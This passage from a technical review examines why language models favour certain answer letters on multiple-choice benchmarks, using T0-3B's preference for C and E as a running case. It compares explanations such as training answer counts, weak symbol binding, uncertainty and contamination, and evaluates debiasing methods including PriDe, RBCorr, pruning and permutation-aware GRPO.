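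On 100 questions from OpenBookQA, Codex and the largest InstructGPT model scored highest. GPT-3 scored about half as high, and GPT-2 and a smaller InstructGPT model scored close to 25%. Adding solved examples to the prompt raised the scores.

A low PPA can have causes other than poor binding. A model could match every letter to its option correctly and still always choose the third option, which would give it a PPA of 25%. A model that keeps switching between two plausible answers will also score low.

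Training on multiple-choice questions does not necessarily remove the bias. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 2 models on MMLU, with only the letter as the target, and then moved all the correct answers in the test to one letter at a time:

| Model | Original accuracy | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 54.6% | 65.7% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 47.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.2% | 54.8% | 64.6% | 56.3% | 61.5% |

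The two models learned from the same questions with the same answer key, but the smaller one did better when the answer was A or C, and the larger one did better when it was B or D. Letter frequencies in the fine-tuning data therefore cannot be the only influence on which letters a model favours, which is a problem for any explanation of T0-3B's preference that relies on letter counts alone.

Xue and colleagues still suspect that the training data matter. Moving the answers changed the models' accuracy by an average of 7.7 and 3.8 points on MMLU, but by only 1.3 and 2.8 points when they were trained and tested on CommonsenseQA. The correct letters were roughly balanced in the CommonsenseQA training data but not in the MMLU data. But the models also had a much higher PPA on CommonsenseQA, so they may have been less affected because they were surer of their answers.

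CoS-E keeps the option order of CommonsenseQA, where the correct answers are balanced across letters, so it is also unlikely to be the source of a large surplus of Cs in T0-3B's training mixture.

To support their view that weak binding is the main cause, Xue and colleagues compared models trained to give only the letter with models trained to give the letter and the option's words. They made ten comparisons, covering two models on four groups of MMLU subjects and on CommonsenseQA. In nine of them, the bias and PPA moved in opposite directions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures depend on how much the answers change when the options are reordered, so they would tend to do this whatever the cause.

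If weak binding keeps a model from connecting its answer to a label, something else has to determine which letter it gives, so weak binding alone does not predict a preference for C. GPT-3 stayed with A when Robinson and colleagues swapped the options pizza and French beans, but another model could choose C in both orders.

Weak binding is a better explanation for E. If a model doesn't use the labels in the prompt, nothing restricts it to those labels. When Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels, Qwen3-8B's internal representation of them changed substantially, which suggests that the model mixes a label's place in the list with its place in the alphabet. A model that does this might occasionally answer with the letter after the last label. But Wong and colleagues did not test for such errors, and they studied only four-option questions.

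In the small 2022 prompt comparison by Strobelt and colleagues, the wording that named A, B, C and D gave the worst accuracy, which also suggests that T0-3B made poor use of labels. A better test would be to ask T0-3B the same RACE questions twice, once for the letter and once for the option's words. If it often gave the right words but the wrong letter, weak binding would be a likely cause.

### Uncertainty between the leading options

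Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, proposed that models change their answers when the options are reordered because they are uncertain which of the top two or three is correct, so position bias determines which one they choose. In one of their examples, the question is what most items in shops are, even during a sale, and "overpriced" and "expensive" are both plausible answers.

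One study tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT on five sets of questions. For each question, it checked whether any order of the options led to a correct answer and whether any led to a wrong one. The sensitivity gap is the difference between the best and worst accuracy when the order is chosen separately for each question. It ranged from 13.1 points on logic puzzles to 53.0 on abstract algebra for GPT-4, and from 43.1 to 74.1 for InstructGPT. These gaps are not comparable with those from moving every correct answer to the same letter, because here the most harmful order could differ from question to question.

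Several results support the link with uncertainty:

- The gap was larger where the models made more errors. Across the ten combinations of model and question set, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.81.
- More than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 changed its answer also made InstructGPT change its answer.
- The models said that more than one option could be a highly probable answer for over 94% of the questions on which they changed their answers. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate for the other questions.

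Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also had the models rank the options and then removed all but the top two. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 put the correct answer in its top two 95.1% of the time. It scored 84.2% with only those two options left, compared with 84.3% with all five. This shows only that removing the lower-ranked options did not improve accuracy. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka took it as evidence of position bias, but GPT-4 may have preferred the wrong option of the two regardless of position.

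Their placement test is better evidence. On CommonsenseQA, moving only the top two options to their best and worst places reproduced 62.9% of GPT-4's sensitivity gap and 71.7% of InstructGPT's. When they kept the top two next to each other in fixed places and moved only the other options, 22.7% and 38.3% of the gaps remained. The effect was strongest when the top two options were first and last. With five options, GPT-4 was most likely to choose its preferred option when that option was at A and its rival at E, while InstructGPT was most likely to do so when its preferred option was at E and the rival at A.

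Models that answer questions about images show a similar effect. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose letters fairly evenly on easy questions but chose A nearly three times as often as expected on hard ones. InternVL2.5-8B stayed more balanced, although its slight preference for A also grew with difficulty.

Uncertainty may also explain why instruction tuning seems to help in only some tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar preference for A in base and instruction-tuned models on survey questions. Bhatt and Ivanova found that instruction-tuned models spread their answers more evenly on tasks with correct answers. If tuning helps a model find the correct answer, the model guesses less often, but this cannot help on a survey question about an unknown person.

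Not every study finds a link between a model's accuracy and its sensitivity to option order. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) kept the correct answer at D and swapped the first two options. The swap significantly affected the models' answers, but the change in accuracy had no clear relation to their original accuracy. This is a narrow test because it moved only two wrong options. If a model's two most likely answers were the correct one and the wrong option at C, the swap moved neither.

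Uncertainty about the correct answer could have let a weak preference for C affect T0-3B's choices on RACE. But uncertainty alone would not make C the most common mistake in every group, unless the most tempting wrong answers happened to be at C. It also would not explain why the model would choose E, which has no content. At most, it could make E relatively more likely by lowering the probability of the leading letters.

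### Why contamination is a different bias

Models can often choose the correct option without seeing the question. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models on six benchmarks with only the options in the prompt. Qwen2-72B scored more than 50% on four of the benchmarks, compared with about 25% for guessing.

They call this "answer bias" and attribute it mainly to contamination. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B on questions from 15 MMLU subjects, then compared its scores on those subjects with its scores on 15 others, again withholding the questions during testing. They did the same for Llama-3-8B with CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark.

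| Model and benchmark | Trained subjects, before → after | Other subjects, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 30.8% → 63.1% | 27.7% → 36.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CMMLU | 33.3% → 62.9% | 32.0% → 34.4% |

The much larger gains on the trained subjects show that models can remember answers from the options alone. The 8.8-point gain on the other MMLU subjects suggests that Llama-2-7B also learned some general clues to the correct option.

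Shuffling the options hardly changed the scores. On ARC-Challenge, average accuracy without the questions went from 38.37% to 38.19%. Cao and colleagues reasonably concluded that selection bias was not the main cause of the high scores. But the models may still have had a selection bias, since a preference for a letter doesn't necessarily affect average accuracy on a balanced test.

Contamination makes a model more likely to choose the correct option, while selection bias makes it favour a letter or position even when the option there is wrong. A model can recognise correct options and still have a selection bias, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Ovcharov's test with hidden exam questions.

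Contamination cannot explain the T0-3B pattern. If the web text used for pretraining had included RACE questions, the model might have given more correct answers. This would not have made it choose C when A, B or D was correct, or answer E.

### Comparing and combining the causes

The table shows what each cause would do on its own. "Relabelling" means replacing A to D with unfamiliar labels that are about equally common in text, such as R, S, N and L.

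| Cause | Favoured letter | Invalid letters | Would relabelling remove the bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer counts in training | A, B and C equally, ahead of D | E possible, but rarely the first choice | Yes, if the new labels were not training targets |
| Letter frequency in text | A, or I if it is a label | Possible, but C and E unlikely | Mostly, though position bias may grow |
| Weak symbol binding | None in particular | Yes | No, and unfamiliar labels may make it worse |
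| Uncertainty between leading options | None in particular | Not by itself | No |
| Contamination | The correct letter | No | No, if the model remembers the option's words |

No cause in the table predicts both that the model will prefer C to A and B and that it will often answer E. Removing the labels would not identify the cause, because it also changes how the model has to answer, as the earlier label-removal experiments showed.

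Weak binding and answer counts could work together. Suppose T0-3B ignored the labels on 40% of RACE questions and instead chose letters at random in proportion to their estimated shares of its training targets. These guesses would make up the following shares of all its answers:

- A, B and C: 40% × 26.6%, or about 10.6% each
- D: 40% × 17.9%, or about 7.2%
- E: 40% × 2.4%, or about 1%

If it used only the shares from five-option CoS-E questions, E would rise to 8%, but all five letters would then be equally common. This combination could therefore produce some invalid answers, but it would not favour C over A and B. A preference for the third position could explain why C is favoured.

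Uncertainty would strengthen the effect of any preference learned from answer counts. Word frequency could also add to the effect of answer counts, but it would favour A, which would make a preference for C less likely. Contamination would hide the effect on questions whose answers the model had memorised, since it would not be guessing.

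## Correcting the bias

A user can reduce selection bias without knowing its cause. Anyone can change the prompt and compare answers, but other methods require access to the model's token probabilities or weights, or control over its training data.

### With access to answers only

Asking the model to be fair does not help much. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias. RStd, the spread of recall between letters, rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC-Challenge.

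Asking the question with the options in several orders and taking a vote is more promising. The system in *PageRecall*, which runs on Claude Sonnet 5, took a majority vote over three orders and kept the original answer if all three disagreed. On the 50 test questions, voting changed four answers, all from wrong to right, which raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. This took two extra calls per question.

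Four changes are weak evidence, and *PageRecall* acknowledges that the sample is small. If voting were as likely to spoil an answer as to correct it, all four changes would be corrections about 6% of the time. Removing the preference for D may not explain the whole gain. The number of D answers fell only from 22 to 20, so at most three of the four corrections replaced a D answer. Voting also cancels some random errors, and asking each question three times with the options in the same order would have shown how much repetition alone contributed.

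Voting can fail when the bias is very strong. A model that always answers D may choose a different text in each of the three orders, and this system would then keep the original D.

A method that needs less computation adds an "I don't know" option to the list. Choi and colleagues tried this because selection bias was stronger among wrong answers, which suggested that models needed a way to express uncertainty. They ignored the added option and took the model's top choice among the original ones. When they had only the model's text response, they chose the option whose words overlapped most with it. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.4% on ARC-Challenge but fell from 52.1% to 51.7% on MMLU-Redux. Claude 3 Sonnet gained 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge and lost 0.3 on MMLU-Redux.

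The dashes and full-text answers that Nowak and colleagues proposed also need only text.

### With access to probabilities

A tester who has token probabilities can average each option's probability over several orders instead of counting votes. Zheng and colleagues used the four rotations. This quadruples the computation, so they also developed PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation", which needs the rotations for only a few questions.

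PriDe assumes that a letter's probability is the product of a standing preference for the letter, $b_i$, and the model's judgement of the text beside it, $q$:

$$P_r(i) = \frac{b_i\, q_{r(i)}}{Z_r}$$

Here $r$ is the rotation, $r(i)$ is the text beside letter $i$ in that rotation, and $Z_r$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a small share of the test questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in all four rotations.
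2. For each of these questions, average the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. Every text has appeared once beside every letter, so the texts contribute equally to all four averages. The differences that remain come from $b_i$.
3. Convert the averages into probabilities that add up to 1, then average these over the chosen questions. The result is the prior, an estimate of the model's standing preference.
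4. Ask each remaining question once, divide each letter's probability by its prior, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

In this invented example, the model favours C:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Prior | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Probability divided by prior | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Corrected probability | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

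The answer changes from C to A. The method doesn't need the correct answers. The prior combines any preference for the letter with any preference for the position.

Averaged over 20 models on ARC-Challenge, the results were:

| Method | Cost | Change in RStd | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the labels | 1× | −5.1 points | −2.9 points |
| PriDe, 5% of questions rotated | 1.15× | −5.6 | +1.3 |
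| PriDe, 40% of questions rotated | 2.2× | −7.3 | +2.9 |
| Average over four rotations | 4× | −8.6 | +5.7 |

With the options rotated in 5% of the questions, PriDe achieved about two-thirds of the full method's reduction in bias but less than a quarter of its gain in accuracy. Averaging over rotations probably helps partly by cancelling errors other than the bias. Zheng and colleagues compare this averaging to combining the judgements of several experts.

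PriDe can overcorrect a model that has little bias. The RStd of Llama-2-70B rose from 2.3 to 5.2 points on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy also fell slightly when the prior came from a very different subject. A prior from a different benchmark could cause larger failures. Llama-2-7B chose A far too often on some benchmarks but almost never on HellaSwag, so a prior from one of those benchmarks would make it choose A even less often on HellaSwag. Closed models that don't reveal probabilities are also expensive to correct. For GPT-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities from 100 sampled answers.

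Bhatt and Ivanova's RBCorr estimates the preference from questions with known answers. The tester takes 100 questions on which each label is correct equally often and averages each label's log probability over them. To correct the answers to all other questions, the tester subtracts these averages from the log probabilities. This is equivalent to dividing the probabilities, as PriDe does, but RBCorr needs no reordering. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with two solved examples in the prompt. Bias is the total variation distance from the answer key.

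| Test | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| bAbI, yes-or-no questions about short texts | 59.0% → 87.9% | 0.410 → 0.009 |
| SNLI, three ways two sentences can relate | 49.0% → 54.4% | 0.333 → 0.111 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 52.1% → 52.3% | 0.146 → 0.038 |
| MMLU, social science | 69.7% → 69.4% | 0.038 → 0.078 |

RBCorr was very effective on some questions with two or three options, but it hardly changed accuracy on questions with four options. On social science questions, it doubled a bias that had been small.

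The correction also has to match the model, the dataset and the prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova counted the transfer of a correction to a new setting as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the bias reduction and the accuracy gain. Only 21.9% of transfers between datasets and 10.4% of those between models or between prompts succeeded. On four Llama 2 models, RBCorr and PriDe reduced RStd on MMLU by similar amounts, and each did better on two.

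Neither method deals with invalid options, because both rescale only the listed letters. If a model would have written an unlisted letter such as E, the correction hides that error.

### With access to the weights

Choi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from inside the model. They gave models questions with the options in different orders and compared the internal state when the answer was wrong with the state when it was right. They averaged this difference over 32 questions and treated it as the bias. The output matrix turns the final state into logits, and they pruned the rows that interacted most with the difference by setting them to zero. Pruning adds no computation once it is done, but it could harm other abilities because the model uses the same matrix to produce every token.

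The table shows results on ARC-Challenge for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. A lower CKLD means the model's letter shares are closer to those in the answer key. The first four rows use letter probabilities, and the last uses generated text.

| Change | Llama-3 accuracy | Llama-3 CKLD | Mistral accuracy | Mistral CKLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 0.494 | 67.4% | 0.040 |
| Pruning | 56.7% | 0.302 | 67.2% | 0.040 |
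| "I don't know" option | 60.7% | 0.231 | 69.8% | 0.019 |
| Both | 65.3% | 0.124 | 69.5% | 0.019 |
| None, answer read from text | 65.7% | 0.007 | 55.2% | 0.036 |

Pruning helped Llama-3 but not Mistral, and the added option helped both models more than pruning did. For Llama-3, reading the answer from the text worked as well as the two corrections together and left much less bias, so part of the original bias may have come from how the answers were read. Choi and colleagues added the logits of "A" with and without a preceding space, which multiplies the two probabilities instead of adding them and could have distorted the letter shares.

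The method in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* uses LoRA to train a small add-on to the model. Training penalises changes in an option's probability when the options are reordered. A model could avoid this penalty by giving every option the same probability, so a second penalty discourages near-equal probabilities. Training needs no correct answers and took about one and a half to two and a half minutes on each of three datasets. Afterwards, the model needs to answer each question only once.

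Across three models of about 3 billion parameters and four datasets, the variation in option probabilities fell by 59% on average, and the share of answers that changed when the options were reversed fell by 52%. But because the training rewards consistency and not accuracy, a model can become consistently wrong. On medical exam questions, the variation in Llama-3.2-3B fell almost to zero while its accuracy fell from 37.0% to 32.1%.

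The add-on could also fail badly on a new dataset. The table shows accuracy on QASC, which has eight options per question:

| Add-on trained on | Options in training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No add-on | – | 89.5% | 48.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 30.1% | 24.0% |
| MedMCQA, medical exams | 4 | 85.9% | 24.4% |
| TeleQnA, telecommunications | 2–5 | 83.4% | 13.7% |

The number of options in the training questions can't be the only cause of the lower accuracy on longer lists. Qwen's accuracy collapsed after training on ARC-Challenge but hardly changed after training on MedMCQA, although both have four options. A third model, Phi-2, improved from 15.8% to 92.7% with the ARC-Challenge add-on. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the paper gives different baselines for some models in different tables.

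Another approach is to hide the order of the options from the model. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024) introduced Set-Based Prompting, which feeds the options to the model in parallel instead of one after another, so their order cannot affect the output. The method needs no training, but the prompts had to drop the usual numbers or letters, which slightly reduced accuracy. The parallel format is also unfamiliar to the model. Brown and McIlroy-Young (2025), in *Order Independence with Finetuning*, trained models on this format and significantly improved their accuracy with it, including on two benchmarks not used for training.

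Reinforcement learning can reward a model for answers that are both correct and consistent across option orders. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed PriDe) presented each training question with its options in five orders and sampled eight responses per order. A response gained a point if it was correct and lost one if it was wrong. It gained another point if it chose the most common option among all 40 responses, and lost one if it didn't. Training then made the responses that scored above the average of the 40 more likely. Ordinary GRPO compares responses only within the same order, so it doesn't penalise a model for doing well in one order and badly in another.

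The table compares three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all of which reasoned before answering. Consistency is the average share of the 24 possible orders in which the model gave its most common answer. TinyMMLU is a small sample of MMLU.

| Training | ARC accuracy | ARC consistency | TinyMMLU accuracy | TinyMMLU consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.6% | 84.2% | 62.4% | 74.3% |
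| Ordinary GRPO, shuffled orders | 89.0% | 92.1% | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| Permutation-aware GRPO | 89.3% | 92.9% | 67.9% | 81.9% |

Ordinary training on the shuffled questions produced most of the improvement. The permutation-aware version added little except in consistency on TinyMMLU. Training takes a lot of compute, with 40 responses per question, but the finished model needs only one.

The letters were always in alphabetical order during training, but on the multiple-choice tests the model stayed consistent when they appeared out of order. On ARC-Challenge, consistency was 95.6% when only the letters moved and 91.9% when the options moved with their letters, but accuracy fell from 89.3% to about 81% in both cases. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues did not report how the original model performed with these labels, so some of the drop may be due to the unusual format.

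### With control of the training data

A developer who controls the training data could shuffle the options, vary the labels and balance the answer counts. Shuffling has the most experimental support. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 guessed evenly only after training on a balanced answer key, and the MIT thesis also found higher accuracy with balanced data. The ordinary GRPO result is consistent with this, but there was no run on unshuffled questions, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from shuffling.

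Shuffling the options takes almost no work, but it doesn't suit every question. An option such as "both A and B" stops making sense when the others move. In WIQA, where C always means "no effect", shuffling would also require new instructions.

The argument for varying the labels is based on the answer-count hypothesis rather than a direct test. If a question used A to D in one training example and R, S, N and L in another, no single letter would be the target as often. The model would also have to read the labels in the prompt, which might improve symbol binding. But unfamiliar labels could make training harder.

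Balancing the answer counts is also untested as a remedy, and could make the bias worse if done carelessly. D is correct less often than C because some questions have only three options, so reweighting the datasets cannot close the gap while any of those questions remain. A developer could instead make D correct more often in longer lists. In T0-3B's mixture, D would have to be the answer to about 35% of the four-option questions to become as common overall as A, B and C. A model that adjusts to the length of the list would then learn to favour D on four-option questions.

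A safer approach is to give every question the same number of options and spread the correct answers evenly across the letters. For T0-3B, this could mean removing a wrong option from each CoS-E question and adding one to each three-option question, so that E is never a target. This requires writing plausible wrong answers, and it might lower accuracy on lists of other lengths, since Guo and colleagues found that models generally did best on lists about as long as those in training.

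### Why a successful correction does not identify the cause

PriDe would measure a model's preference for C and divide it out in the same way whether the preference came from the model's training targets, the letter's frequency in ordinary text or its place in the list. If PriDe removed T0-3B's preference for C, we would know roughly how strong the preference was but not where it came from.

A correction can also work for a different reason than its developers intended. Choi and colleagues added the option "I don't know" so that models could show uncertainty. Adding "I know the answer" instead also raised Llama-3's accuracy on MMLU-Redux, from 41.8% to 45.6%, although it gives the model no way to express doubt. "I don't know" raised accuracy further, to 47.3% alone and 48.3% with pruning, so uncertainty may explain part of the effect. For Mistral, adding "I know the answer" cut accuracy from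 46.4% to 9.7%. Choi and colleagues write that the root causes of selection bias "remain poorly understood".

Even if changing the training data reduced the bias, that would not show what caused it. Fine-tuning on questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters can teach a model to rely more on the options' contents, which would weaken a preference for C even if that preference came from pretraining.
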